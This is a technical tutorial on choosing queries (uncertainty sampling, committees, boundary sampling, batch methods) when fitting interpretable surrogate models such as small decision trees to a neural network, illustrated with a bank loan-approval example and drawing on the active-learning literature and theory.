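# Choosing Queries by Uncertainty and Disagreement When Fitting Interpretable Surrogates to a Neural Network

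## Fitting a readable model by querying a network

A surrogate is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, a set of if-then rules or a short formula, fitted to imitate the outputs of a neural network. The network's computation is spread over thousands or billions of numerical weights, and reading them seldom explains why two similar inputs get different outputs. Anyone can read a small tree from top to bottom, but it helps explain the network only to the extent that its outputs match the network's.

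Suppose a bank uses a network to sort loan applications into "approve" and "decline", and an analyst wants a decision tree of depth 3 that makes roughly the same decisions. Each application would pass through at most three yes/no tests, such as whether income is above 30,000 or whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years, and end in one of at most eight leaves, each labelled "approve" or "decline". To grow the tree, the analyst needs applications labelled with the network's decisions. These are easy to get because the network returns a decision for any application, real or made up. A network used this way is called a labelling oracle, and its labels are whatever it outputs, including mistakes. A query is one input sent to the network for its label, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the analyst can make.

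*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the classic version, an algorithm named Trepan. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples lower in the tree, because every test divides the training examples between two branches. With 1,000 past applications, equal splits leave only 250 for each test on the loan tree's third level, and unequal splits can leave a dozen. Trepan generates extra inputs that satisfy all the tests higher up the branch and gets the network's label for each. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples for every split.

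The analyst still has to decide which inputs to send to the network. They can choose inputs where the current surrogate's output is least certain (uncertainty sampling), where several surrogates fitted to the same queries disagree (a committee), or near which the network's decision changes (boundary sampling). A surrogate built in any of these ways is usually also fitted to more labelled inputs than the bank's archive could supply, so it is easy to attribute a gain to how the queries were chosen when it came from how many there were.

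### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how often the surrogate's output matches the network's, and the figure means something only for a stated distribution of inputs. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $\mu$ for the distribution. For a classifier,

$$\text{fidelity}_\mu(g,f)=\Pr_{X\sim\mu}\,[\,g(X)=f(X)\,].$$

The analyst estimates fidelity by setting aside some applications, running both models on them and counting the matches. With 1,000 such applications and a true fidelity of 0.90, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a half-point lead for one way of choosing queries could easily be noise.

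Accuracy compares a model with the truth, here whether the borrower repaid. Two models can be almost equally accurate and still often disagree, so similar accuracy guarantees very little about fidelity. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, fitted trees to networks on 25 public data sets. On a set of 1,000 German credit cases, the network was right 64.9% of the time and the tree 64.7%, but they agreed in only 82.3% of cases, even though these trees were much larger than the bank's. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so only the network was right in roughly 9% of cases and only the tree in roughly another 9%. For the same reason, the two accuracies on any one distribution cannot differ by more than one minus the fidelity, so high fidelity guarantees similar accuracy.

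Fidelity is the relevant measure when the goal is to explain the network. If the network wrongly declines every applicant under 25, a good surrogate also declines them, and the analyst can see the fault in the tree. But reports often omit the baseline fidelity that a trivial tree would achieve. If the network approves 90% of applicants, a tree with a single leaf marked "approve" has a fidelity of 0.90.

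Some networks output a number, such as a probability of default, and then exact matches are too much to ask. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the average squared disagreement,

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big],$$

where lower is better. Probabilities also carry more information to the surrogate during fitting: 0.51 and 0.99 both turn into the same "hard" verdict once rounded, and the difference between a borderline case and a clear one disappears. To supply the missing floor, Burger divides $D_\mu(g,f)$ by the disagreement of some simple reference predictor and subtracts the ratio from one. When the reference is the network's own average output, the result is the familiar $R^2$,

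$$R^2(f,g)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-g(X))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))},$$

which Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, adopts as the fidelity of a linear surrogate. His medical-insurance example shows the gap from accuracy again. The linear surrogate reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network, but only 0.67 against the actual costs, where a plain linear model fitted straight to the data managed 0.78.

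### Two distributions and two baselines

The distribution $\mu$ in these formulas is the evaluation distribution, on which the analyst measures fidelity. For the bank, it might be next year's applicants. The surrogate's training inputs come from the fitting distribution, which can differ from $\mu$. Every active method makes the two differ by design, because it over-samples the applications it scores as informative.

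One of Burger's experiments shows how much the evaluation distribution matters. He fitted simple surrogates to describe a network's behaviour in the neighbourhoods of 50 points close to its decision boundary. The mean squared disagreement between the surrogates and the network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 for the same surrogates close to the central points. The overall figure is an average of regional figures weighted by how often inputs fall in each region, so a surrogate can be badly wrong in a small region without the overall figure rising much.

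Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a surrogate was fitted to and those it is later applied to. The bank might fit its tree to data from salaried applicants and then apply it to freelancers. Eshbaugh creates such a shift by fitting to homes in the middle 80% of the income range and testing on homes at the two ends.

An analyst can judge whether choosing queries helped by comparing the result with two baselines. The training-set baseline is a surrogate fitted only to the original training inputs, with the network's labels in place of the true ones. Johansson and colleagues' uncalibrated trees, the source of the German figures, are surrogates of this kind. The random baseline uses the same number of queries as the active method but draws them without regard to their usefulness. The active method may beat the training-set baseline only because it uses more labels, but if it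 beats a random baseline drawn from the same source of inputs, that is evidence that choosing the queries helped.

In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted trees of 31 nodes to large generated samples, drawing a new sample for each branch, and compared them with trees of the same size fitted to the relabelled training set. For a network that classifies wines by origin, agreement with the network was 0.913 using the generated samples and 0.905 using the training set, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They report no random-sampling baseline with the same number of labels, so the difference could be due to sampling branch by branch or to using more labels.

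Lu and Ester (2019), in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, came closer to separating the two. They used a short set of if-then rules to imitate a five-layer network trained to predict income from census records. Their search improves the rules through small edits, and it queries the network again whenever it lacks the evidence to choose between the leading edits.

| How Lu and Ester fitted the rules | Agreement with the network | F1 score |
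|---|---|---|
| Relabelled training records only | 88.4% | 0.690 |
| Same, plus synthetic inputs added beforehand | 89.5% | 0.735 |
| Same number of synthetic inputs, queried during the search | 89.7% | 0.741 |

The extra inputs alone brought 1.1 of the 1.3 points gained in agreement. The remaining 0.2 points amount to about ten records in a test set of about 4,900. Lu and Ester conclude that building the queries into the algorithm works better than enlarging the data in advance. For their own rule learner, the figures support this only weakly, though the active version needed fewer rules (24 against 28).

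### A network in place of a human labeller

The methods for choosing queries come from active learning, a branch of machine learning developed for problems where human labels are expensive. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites speech recordings on which marking the individual sounds takes 400 times as long as the audio lasts. In his example of sorting baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave 81% accuracy, compared with 73% for 30 chosen at random.

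A network can label any input of the right format at any time. If it is deterministic, it always gives the same input the same label, so repeating queries to average out mistakes is unnecessary. Querying it is often close to free. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, treat copying a classifier as a problem distinct from learning. In copying, the labels contain no contradictions and the supply of inputs is endless, so a flexible enough copy can in principle reach zero error. They write that keeping the number of queries down "could still be desirable" but is not necessary.

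The loan tree is not flexible enough to match that description. With eight leaves, it is almost certainly a misspecified surrogate, meaning one from a class too limited to reproduce the network exactly. The network's decisions will sometimes differ between applications that pass the same three tests, and within a leaf these differences look just like noise, even if the network always returns the same decision for the same application.

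Human labellers also restrict where queries can come from. In pool-based selection, the method picks queries from a stock of unlabelled inputs, such as the bank's archive of applications. In query synthesis, a program generates new inputs. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried synthesis in 1992 with people labelling images of handwritten characters, many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. A network still returns a label for such a hybrid, but the label may describe its behaviour on an input that nobody will ever submit. Lu and Ester combine the two approaches by generating a pool of synthetic records and then selecting from it.

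It is easy to generate unrealistic synthetic inputs. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of census records and found that about 73% of the results were impossible, such as records with negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. This is probably because capital gains and capital losses are zero for most people, so symmetric noise makes each of them negative about half the time. Trepan's generator has a milder version of this problem. It draws each feature separately, subject to the constraints of the branch, so it can pair an age of 19 with thirty years in the same job.

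Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, compared candidate sources (the pools or generators that supply possible queries). They took 100 or 400 examples from each of 30 data sets, trained a large ensemble of trees as the opaque model, and used it to label enough generated inputs to bring the readable tree's training set to 100,000 examples. Starting from 400 examples, trees of at most eight leaves tended to be less accurate when trained with added uniformly random inputs than when trained on the original examples alone. Generators that stayed close to the real records improved both accuracy and fidelity. Real unlabelled records tended to give even more accurate models, although there were always fewer than 10,000 of them and the generated samples were at least ten times larger. The opaque models were not neural networks, but the procedure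 treats both the same way.

### When the query budget matters

It helps to split the surrogate's disagreement with the network into two parts. Let $g^*$ be the depth-3 tree with the highest fidelity of all. Then

$$1-\text{fid}(g)=\big[1-\text{fid}(g^*)\big]+\big[\text{fid}(g^*)-\text{fid}(g)\big].$$

The size of the tree fixes $1-\text{fid}(g^*)$, so better queries can only reduce the gap in fidelity between the fitted tree and $g^*$. If the best possible loan tree has a fidelity of 0.91 and 5,000 random queries already give 0.905, a better selection rule can add at most 0.005.

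With a small network and a table of loan data, an ordinary computer can produce 100,000 labels in seconds, so it is sensible simply to draw a large random sample from a realistic source. The choice of source still matters. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) used data on 1,328 mortgages from the bank BBVA in Mexico. They copied a boosted-tree model, again not a neural network, into a decision tree of unlimited size, using one million synthetic applicants drawn uniformly at random. The original was right on 79% of real test loans and the copy on 73.9%, so by the bound given earlier, the two must have disagreed on at least 5% of those loans. About 77% of the borrowers repaid, so predicting repayment for everyone would have been more accurate than the copy. A million labels were not enough, probably because uniform draws over 19 attributes rarely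 resemble real applicants.

Choosing queries carefully is worth the trouble when each one costs money or takes time. In November 2026, the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a large language model, listed a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If the bank had such a model judge applications of 500 tokens each and return a five-token verdict, 100,000 queries would cost about $420. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, 100,000 queries would cost about $4,400, while 500 well-chosen queries would cost $22. Delay can be a bigger problem than price. If each query takes ten seconds and they run one after another, 100,000 queries take eleven and a half days.

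Rare but important regions are another reason to choose queries rather than sample at random. Suppose 1% of applicants are self-employed with large assets, and the analyst wants 500 of them to learn how the network treats that group. Random sampling needs about 50,000 queries to find them, whereas a method that targets them needs little more than 500. Overall fidelity will barely change, since even total failure on this group lowers it by only one percentage point, so the analyst has to measure fidelity within the group to see any benefit.

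Finally, the program that fits the surrogate may limit how many labels an analyst can use. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) covers solvers that search for the provably best small tree or rule list. An analyst can use them to fit a surrogate by replacing the true labels with the network's outputs. Many such solvers add variables or constraints for every training example and slow down sharply as the sample grows. An analyst with 100,000 free labels may be able to use only a few thousand, and must then choose which ones to keep.

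## How each selection rule picks a query

Uncertainty sampling, committees and boundary sampling all run inside the same loop. They differ in how they score possible queries.

1. The analyst queries the network on a small starting set, usually a random one.
2. A learning program fits a surrogate, or a committee of them, to the labelled inputs.
3. The program draws candidates from the candidate source and scores each one.
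4. The analyst sends the best-scoring candidate, or a batch of candidates, to the network.
5. The program adds the new labels to the training set and refits.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the query budget runs out or fidelity stops improving.

*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) starts with 20 labelled examples and adds one per round. It uses one set of trees to choose the queries and fits a separate tree to make the predictions. The bank's analyst could likewise choose queries with a committee of deeper trees and then fit a single depth-3 tree to the results. But examples that suit one kind of model do not always suit another. Settles cites decision trees that learned well from examples chosen by a very different classifier, but also a case in which sentences chosen by one grammar-parsing program worked badly for other parsers.

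The random baseline uses the same loop but replaces the scores in step 3 with a random draw from the same candidate source. For a fair comparison, the query count for each version must include every call to the network, including calls for the starting set and for scoring. Measuring fidelity also takes queries. A test set of 1,000 applications needs twice as many as a training set of 500, although all the methods being compared can share it. The active version also produces an unbalanced training set, which importance weights (factors that correct for over-sampling) can partly correct when the program fits the final tree.

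Some stopping rules end the loop when the learner's confidence levels off. In Settles's experience, money or time usually runs out first. For the loan tree, such a rule would have to test for a plateau rather than near-certainty, because some of the eight leaves will probably stay mixed however many labels the learner collects.

### Uncertainty sampling

The name "uncertainty sampling" comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994), which used the method to recognise rare topics in news headlines. Lewis and Gale trained a classifier on three headlines known to be on the topic, applied it to about 319,000 others and looked up the correct labels of four whose estimated probability of being on the topic was close to 0.5. Then they retrained it and repeated the process 249 times, for about 1,000 labels in all. This took up to 500 times fewer labels than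 random sampling to reach the same performance. Much of that gain probably came from the rarity of the topics, since a random sample consists almost entirely of obvious negatives. The gain would be much smaller for a bank whose network approves 60% of applicants, because a random sample would include many approvals and many rejections.

Three formulas are common. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the surrogate's probability for class $y$ at input $x$, and let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be its most and second most probable classes. In a tree, $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of labelled examples in the leaf containing $x$ that belong to class $y$, so a leaf with 15 approvals and 5 refusals gives "approve" a probability of 0.75.

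$$\text{least confidence}(x)=1-p(\hat y_1\mid x)$$

$$\text{margin}(x)=p(\hat y_1\mid x)-p(\hat y_2\mid x)$$

$$\text{entropy}(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

Depending on the rule, the program queries the candidate with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. Entropy, measured here in bits, is 0 when the surrogate is certain and 1 when it is evenly split between two classes.

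With two classes, all three formulas rank candidates in the same order, by how close the probability is to 0.5. With more classes, they can disagree. Suppose the bank's network can also refer an application to a loan officer, and the surrogate gives one applicant probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three outcomes, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Least confidence and entropy pick the second applicant, who scores higher on both (0.6 against 0.5, and 1.57 bits against 1). Margin picks the first, who has the smaller margin (0 against 0.1). Only margin treats every tie between the two leading classes as maximal uncertainty, which is partly why *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (Ghose and Ravindran, 2019) uses it. Settles reports mixed results from experiments comparing the formulas. He suggests that margin and least confidence suit a learner that has to avoid classification errors,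 which favours them when fidelity means the share of matching labels.

When the network outputs a number, the rule uses the surrogate's variance instead of entropy. For a regression tree, it queries in the leaf where the network's outputs vary most.

### Committees

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposes training an even number of learners on the same labels and querying an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. The paper illustrates this with the game of high-low, in which a player guesses a hidden number and is told whether each guess is too high or too low. In the bank example, suppose the network approves everyone above some income, and so far it has declined an applicant earning 20,000 and approved one earning 60,000. The committee is a set of cut-offs drawn at random between those incomes. If the committee is large, the income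 that splits it evenly is close to 40,000, so the network's answer rules out about half the remaining range. An even split yields one bit of information, the most a yes/no answer can give.

Seung and colleagues draw their committee from the version space, the set of all learners that fit every label so far, and assume that one of these learners matches the target exactly. The loan tree is misspecified, so after enough queries the version space will be empty. Every tree on the committee will then get some labels wrong, and an even split in their votes no longer guarantees that the new label will rule out half of the candidate trees.

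The simplest measure of disagreement counts votes. If $V(y)$ of the $K$ surrogates choose class $y$ for input $x$,

$$\text{vote entropy}(x)=-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{K}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{K}.$$

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the variance of the members' predictions $g_k(x)$ around their mean $\bar g(x)$:

$$\text{committee variance}(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big(g_k(x)-\bar g(x)\big)^2.$$

The mutual-information score also takes account of how sure each member is. Houlsby and colleagues named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). For a committee with equal weights, it is

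$$I(x)=H\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p_k(\cdot\mid x)\Big]-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H\big[p_k(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy and $p_k$ gives the class probabilities of member $k$. The score is high when the committee's average is uncertain but each member is confident, which can only happen if the members contradict each other. If every member outputs a probability of 0 or 1, the second term is zero and the score equals vote entropy. Settles describes an older measure, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members from their consensus, which is algebraically the same quantity.

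The score is also the number of bits of information that the network's label is expected to reveal about which member is right. Suppose five trees are equally plausible, and three approve an applicant whom the other two decline. Identifying one tree out of five takes $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits. If the network approves the applicant, three trees remain possible, and identifying the right one takes another 1.58 bits. If it declines, two remain possible, and one more bit is needed. The committee estimates the probabilities of these outcomes as 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected remainder is 1.35 bits and the query's score is 0.97 bits.

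*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes BALD for ignoring which inputs the model will have to handle. If five loan trees disagreed completely about 90-year-old applicants, those applicants would score highly as queries even if the bank saw only one a year. The answers would barely change fidelity on next year's applicants.

### Boundary sampling

The surrogate's doubts are only an indirect guide to where the network changes its decision. Boundary sampling looks for those places in the network's own outputs. If $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ are the network's two highest class scores at $x$, the rule picks the candidates with the smallest

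$$m_f(x)=f_1(x)-f_2(x).$$

The analyst has to query a candidate to find out its score, so choosing the 500 applications nearest the boundary from a pool of 10,000 takes 10,000 queries. The fair random baseline is therefore a tree fitted to the labels of 10,000 randomly chosen applications. Comparing with a tree fitted to 500 makes sense only if the number of queries doesn't matter and the fitting program cannot handle more than 500 examples.

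Ghose and Ravindran use a large model's uncertainty to choose training examples for a small tree. They let an optimiser decide how often to draw examples at each level of uncertainty, and found that taking only the most uncertain ones was not the best policy. They aimed to improve accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity, but a tree that imitates a network also needs examples from the broad regions on either side of the boundary, because borderline cases alone don't show which regions hold most of the applicants.

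Bisection finds the boundary using labels alone. The analyst starts with two inputs that the network puts in different classes and queries the point halfway between them. The midpoint replaces whichever end has the same label, and the process repeats. Each query halves the gap, so narrowing a gap of width $w$ to at most $\varepsilon$ takes $\lceil\log_2(w/\varepsilon)\rceil$ queries. If the network declines an applicant earning 20,000 and approves an otherwise identical one earning 60,000, nine queries locate the change to within 100.

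If the decision switches several times along the line, bisection finds only one of the crossings. It also needs a meaningful midpoint, which categorical features such as renting or owning a home don't have. For these features, the analyst can change one at a time and see which change flips the label. More fundamentally, the income cut-off may depend on the applicant's debts, employment and age. Nine queries then locate one point on a sloping boundary, and a tree with at most seven tests can only approximate that boundary with a few steps.

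The rules differ in what they need before they can choose:

| Rule | Needed from the surrogates | Needed from the network before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence, margin, entropy | Class probabilities from one surrogate | Nothing |
| Vote entropy | Class labels from several surrogates | Nothing |
| Committee variance | Numerical outputs from several surrogates | Nothing |
| Mutual information | Class probabilities from several surrogates | Nothing |
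| Boundary sampling by score | Nothing | Class scores for every candidate |
| Boundary sampling by bisection | Nothing | Labels for two inputs of opposite class, then for each midpoint |

Boundary sampling by score doesn't work when the network returns only "approve" or "decline". The uncertainty and committee rules for classes still work, because their probabilities come from the surrogates.

### Five trees and three candidates

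The rules can pick different queries, as in this example. A committee has five trees, and the analyst can make only one query, chosen from candidates A, B and C. Each number in the second and third columns is a probability of "approve".

| Candidate | Trees' outputs | Network's output | Entropy of the trees' mean (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Network's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 from all five | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
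| B | 1 from three, 0 from two | 0.8 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.95 from all five | 0.51 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.02 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, where the average prediction is exactly 0.5. The committee picks B, the only candidate on which the trees disagree. Committee variance also picks B, where it is 0.24, compared with zero for the other two. Boundary sampling picks C, where the network is almost evenly balanced.

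At B, the network's "approve" contradicts two of the trees. At C, its hard label is also "approve", which all five trees already predict, so that label alone changes very little. A second query nearby, across the boundary, would show where a split should go. If the trees are fitted to the network's probabilities instead, C is the most informative of the three points, because the trees' mean is off by 0.44 there, compared with 0.40 at A and 0.20 at B. Neither the uncertainty rule nor the committee can detect the error at C, because the trees are all confident and all wrong by the same amount.

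How to interpret A depends on why the trees output 0.5 for it. In ordinary active learning, the outcome itself might be random. If half of all borrowers with a certain profile repay their loans, another label from that group won't reduce the uncertainty, and a mutual information score of zero is correct. But a deterministic network's labels have no such randomness, and here the network labels A with fairly high confidence. The trees output 0.5 because A falls in a leaf that contains as many approved applicants as declined ones. Either the program has too little data to find the test that separates them, or the tree has already used all its splits.

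If the problem is too little data, A is a good query, and the zero from mutual information is misleading. More labels in that leaf will let the program find the next test, which is why Trepan generates extra examples before each split. If the tree has already used all three levels, more labels can't make the leaf pure. They might still show that an earlier test belongs elsewhere, but uncertainty sampling can keep querying the leaf long after new labels stop helping. The analyst can check whether the leaf is at the depth limit and how many examples it holds, neither of which is part of the entropy score.

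### Why a single tree gives crude scores

Ling and Du (2008) note in *Active Learning with Direct Query Construction* that a decision tree assigns the same probability to every example in a leaf. The loan tree can therefore give at most eight different scores. With 10,000 candidates, the most uncertain leaf might contain a thousand applications, and the rule cannot choose among them.

Small leaves make the scores unreliable as well. One refusal among five examples gives an error rate of 20%, but so do 20 among 100, and the second figure is much more trustworthy. Ling and Du therefore rank leaves by an upper bound on the error rate,

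$$e+1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}},$$

where $e$ is the share of the leaf's $n$ examples that the leaf misclassifies. The bound is 0.55 for one error in five and 0.28 for 20 in 100. It has a blind spot, though. When $e$ is zero the bound is zero as well, so a leaf with two examples, both approved, looks as certain as a leaf with 200. The Laplace correction, a standard remedy that adds one imaginary example of each class, gives the small leaf a probability of 0.75 and the large one 0.995.

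This kind of correction cannot help with a large leaf whose examples all come from one corner of it. The tree's output is confident throughout the leaf, even where the network has never been queried. Lewis and Gale acknowledge that a single classifier tends to underestimate its true uncertainty.

Averaging many trees gives finer scores, and Ling and Du use 100 randomised trees in a second version of their method. Scoring by the entropy of the average is still uncertainty sampling. At candidate A, where five trees all predict 0.5, this entropy is at its maximum but the mutual information is zero.

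### Making the members of a committee differ

A deterministic program grows the same tree every time from the same data, and a committee of identical trees never disagrees. The most common way to vary the trees is the bootstrap. For each tree, the program draws examples from the labelled set with replacement until it has as many as the set contains. On average, a tree misses about 37% of the examples and sees some others more than once. Random forests add variety by letting each split consider only a random subset of the features.

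Different random seeds are enough to produce different committee members if the fitting program makes random choices. In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) fit small, sparse neural networks to the behaviour of simulated decision-makers. They vary both the seed and the penalty on complexity, then pick committee members at random, giving better odds to those that predict held-out data well. Varying the penalty produces simpler and more elaborate explanations of the same behaviour, whereas changing only the seed may produce several versions of one explanation.

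Both bootstrapping and feature subsetting can put poor trees on the committee, and their votes may reflect only the examples or features they missed. In *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025) instead list every small tree whose loss is within a fixed distance of the best tree's, a collection known as the Rashomon set. Disagreement within this set comes from trees that all explain the labels about equally well.

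The list contains many duplicates, because a tree that tests income and then missed payments can classify applicants exactly as one that tests them in the opposite order does. Suppose the list has ten trees, of which eight are versions of one rule and two are versions of another. Where the rules disagree, the vote is eight to two and the vote entropy is 0.72 bits. With one tree per rule, the vote is one to one and the entropy is 1 bit. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick keep one tree for each distinct pattern of classifications.

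*REALITrees* keeps the duplicates. Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues give each tree $h$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta L(h))$, where $L$ is the share of labels it gets wrong plus a penalty for each leaf, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best trees. They argue that a large cluster of similar trees is evidence for the pattern they share. But equivalent trees with the same number of leaves have the same loss and therefore the same weight, so the rule with eight versions still has four times the influence of an equally good rule with two. The number of ways to write a rule as a tree depends on the notation, not the network, so removing the duplicates seems better for fitting a surrogate.

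There is no agreed committee size, though Settles reports good results with only two or three members. The effective number of members matters more, which Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues measure as $\exp(-\sum_h w_h\ln w_h)$, where $w_h$ is the weight of tree $h$. Five equally weighted trees give a value of 5. If one tree carries nearly all the weight, the value is close to 1 and the committee has little disagreement to guide the next query.

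### Choosing a batch

Querying one input at a time makes the best use of each answer, but it can be slow. If each call takes ten seconds, sending 100 at once would cut the time for 100,000 queries from eleven and a half days to under three hours. If each batch is just the 100 highest-scoring inputs, however, those from a single tree could all come from the same leaf, and even with finer scores they tend to be near-copies of each other.

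*BatchBALD* (2019) explains that taking the top-scoring candidates amounts to adding up their mutual information as though none of it overlapped. Suppose trees 1, 2 and 3 approve candidate B and trees 4 and 5 decline it. A near-copy of B splits the trees in the same way, while trees 1, 2 and 4 approve another candidate, D, and the other two decline it. All three candidates score 0.971 bits, so any pair appears to be worth 1.94 bits. But B and its near-copy are together worth only 0.971 bits, because the second label adds no information. B and D are together worth 1.92 bits, because their labels divide the five trees into four groups instead of two, so a joint score picks B and D.

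*Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression* (Kirsch, 2023) does the equivalent for numerical outputs, using covariances. The covariance between two candidates measures how much the committee members' predictions for them vary together. When it is high, labeling one candidate makes the other's label largely redundant. The calculation needs only the predictions, so it works for trees as well as neural networks.

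Simpler methods also help. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, so that no more than half could be exact duplicates. Ling and Du picked leaves at random, with probability proportional to each leaf's error bound. Some such precaution is needed because, according to Settles, a random batch generally does better than one made up of the individually best-scoring queries. An analyst who skipped it could wrongly blame the scoring rule.

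### Where the candidates come from

A rule can choose only from the candidates it receives, either as a fixed pool or as a stream. With a pool, the program can score every application. With a stream, it examines each new application and either queries or discards it. Seung and colleagues used a stream in their simulations, drawing random inputs until the committee disagreed, and observed that the search takes longer as the learners improve. If two trees disagree on one application in 200, the program has to examine about 200 to find a disagreement, and a pool of 1,000 would contain only about five. The applications discarded from a stream use computing time but no queries, because only the surrogates process them.

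Query synthesis avoids the shortage by building an input that fits the selection rule. In one of Ling and Du's methods, the program selects an uncertain leaf, sets the features tested on the path to values that lead there, and fills in the rest at random. In another, it starts from a random example, tries changing each feature, keeps the change that most increases uncertainty, and repeats until no change increases it. Éltető and colleagues search in a similar way for inputs that make their committee disagree, and repeat the search from 128 random starting points because a single search can get stuck.

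Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem when the program searches for a high score than when it generates inputs at random. Surrogates often disagree most where they have no data, and sometimes they have no data because such inputs do not occur. Éltető and colleagues avoid this problem because their inputs are tables of rewards for a simulated agent, and every table is a valid experiment. But a search over loan applications might well arrive at the 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Ling and Du suggest adding an "invalid" class for impossible examples, but the labeller must be able to recognise them, and the bank's network can only approve or decline. If the program then uses one of the tree's seven tests to fit the network's answer for an impossible applicant, only six are left for real ones.

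A compromise is to construct the ideal query and then send the most similar real record in its place. Ling and Du tested this on 12 data sets. Freely constructed queries led to lower error than ordinary selection from a pool on 11 of them. When the nearest pool record replaced each constructed query, error was lower than with ordinary selection on two data sets, higher on four and not clearly different on six, so the gain had come from querying outside the pool. But a decision tree trained on the full data set labelled the constructed queries, so even the strangest example was labelled by rules that another tree could learn. A neural network's decisions on strange inputs may follow no rule that an eight-leaf tree can represent, and in that case queries outside the pool could lower fidelity on real applications.

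## What theory predicts

Theorists of active learning compare how many labels a learner needs to bring its error below a target when it chooses its queries with how many it needs when it draws them at random from the same distribution. The difference is the gain from choosing queries, separate from any gain from having more labels. Its size depends mainly on whether the surrogate class contains the network's function.

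### When the surrogate can match the network exactly

Suppose the bank's network approves every applicant above a certain income, and the surrogate is also a single income cut-off. If income is rescaled so that applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surrogate's error (one minus its fidelity) is the distance between its cut-off and the network's.

With $n$ random queries, neighbouring labelled points lie about $1/n$ apart. If the analyst puts the surrogate's cut-off at the lowest approved point, the average error is about $1/n$, so an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels. Bisection halves the remaining range with every query, so ten queries shrink it to $2^{-10}=1/1024$. An error of one in a million takes about a million random labels, or 20 chosen by bisection. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) gives this as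 the textbook case, in which random sampling needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels to reach a target error $\varepsilon$ and bisection needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. To reach an error of 0.001 by bisecting within a pool, the analyst still needs about 1,000 unlabelled applications, so that one lies close to each midpoint.

A halfspace extends the cut-off to many features. It multiplies each feature by a number, adds up the results and approves if the total is positive, much like a credit scorecard. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) reports that, ignoring smaller factors, learning a halfspace over $d$ features to within error $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $d/\varepsilon$ labels if the queries are random and $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if they are chosen. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, that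 is about 2,000 random queries or 130 chosen ones.

Both rates assume that the network is itself a halfspace. The rate for chosen queries also depends on how the inputs are distributed. It holds if the distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave. Such a density has a single peak and thin tails. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) lists the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution over any convex set as examples. Loan applications fit this assumption poorly because some features are categorical, and salaried and self-employed applicants may form separate peaks.

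### The disagreement coefficient

Both savings have the same source. As labels rule out surrogates, the remaining ones agree on more and more inputs, and the learner can stop querying where they agree. The disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures how fast the disputed region shrinks. Let $B(g,r)$ be the set of surrogates that differ from $g$ on at most a share $r$ of inputs, and let $\mathrm{DIS}(B)$ be the inputs on which at least two members of $B$ give different outputs. Then

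$$\theta=\sup_{g}\,\sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr[X\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(g,r))]}{r}.$$

For a single cut-off, the surrogates within $r$ of $g$ are those whose cut-offs lie at most $r$ to either side. They disagree on a strip of width $2r$, so $\theta=2$. Halving $r$ also halves this strip, and each halving takes about as many queries as the last, so the total number of queries grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) proves logarithmic growth for its own algorithm whenever $\theta$ is bounded and the class contains the target.

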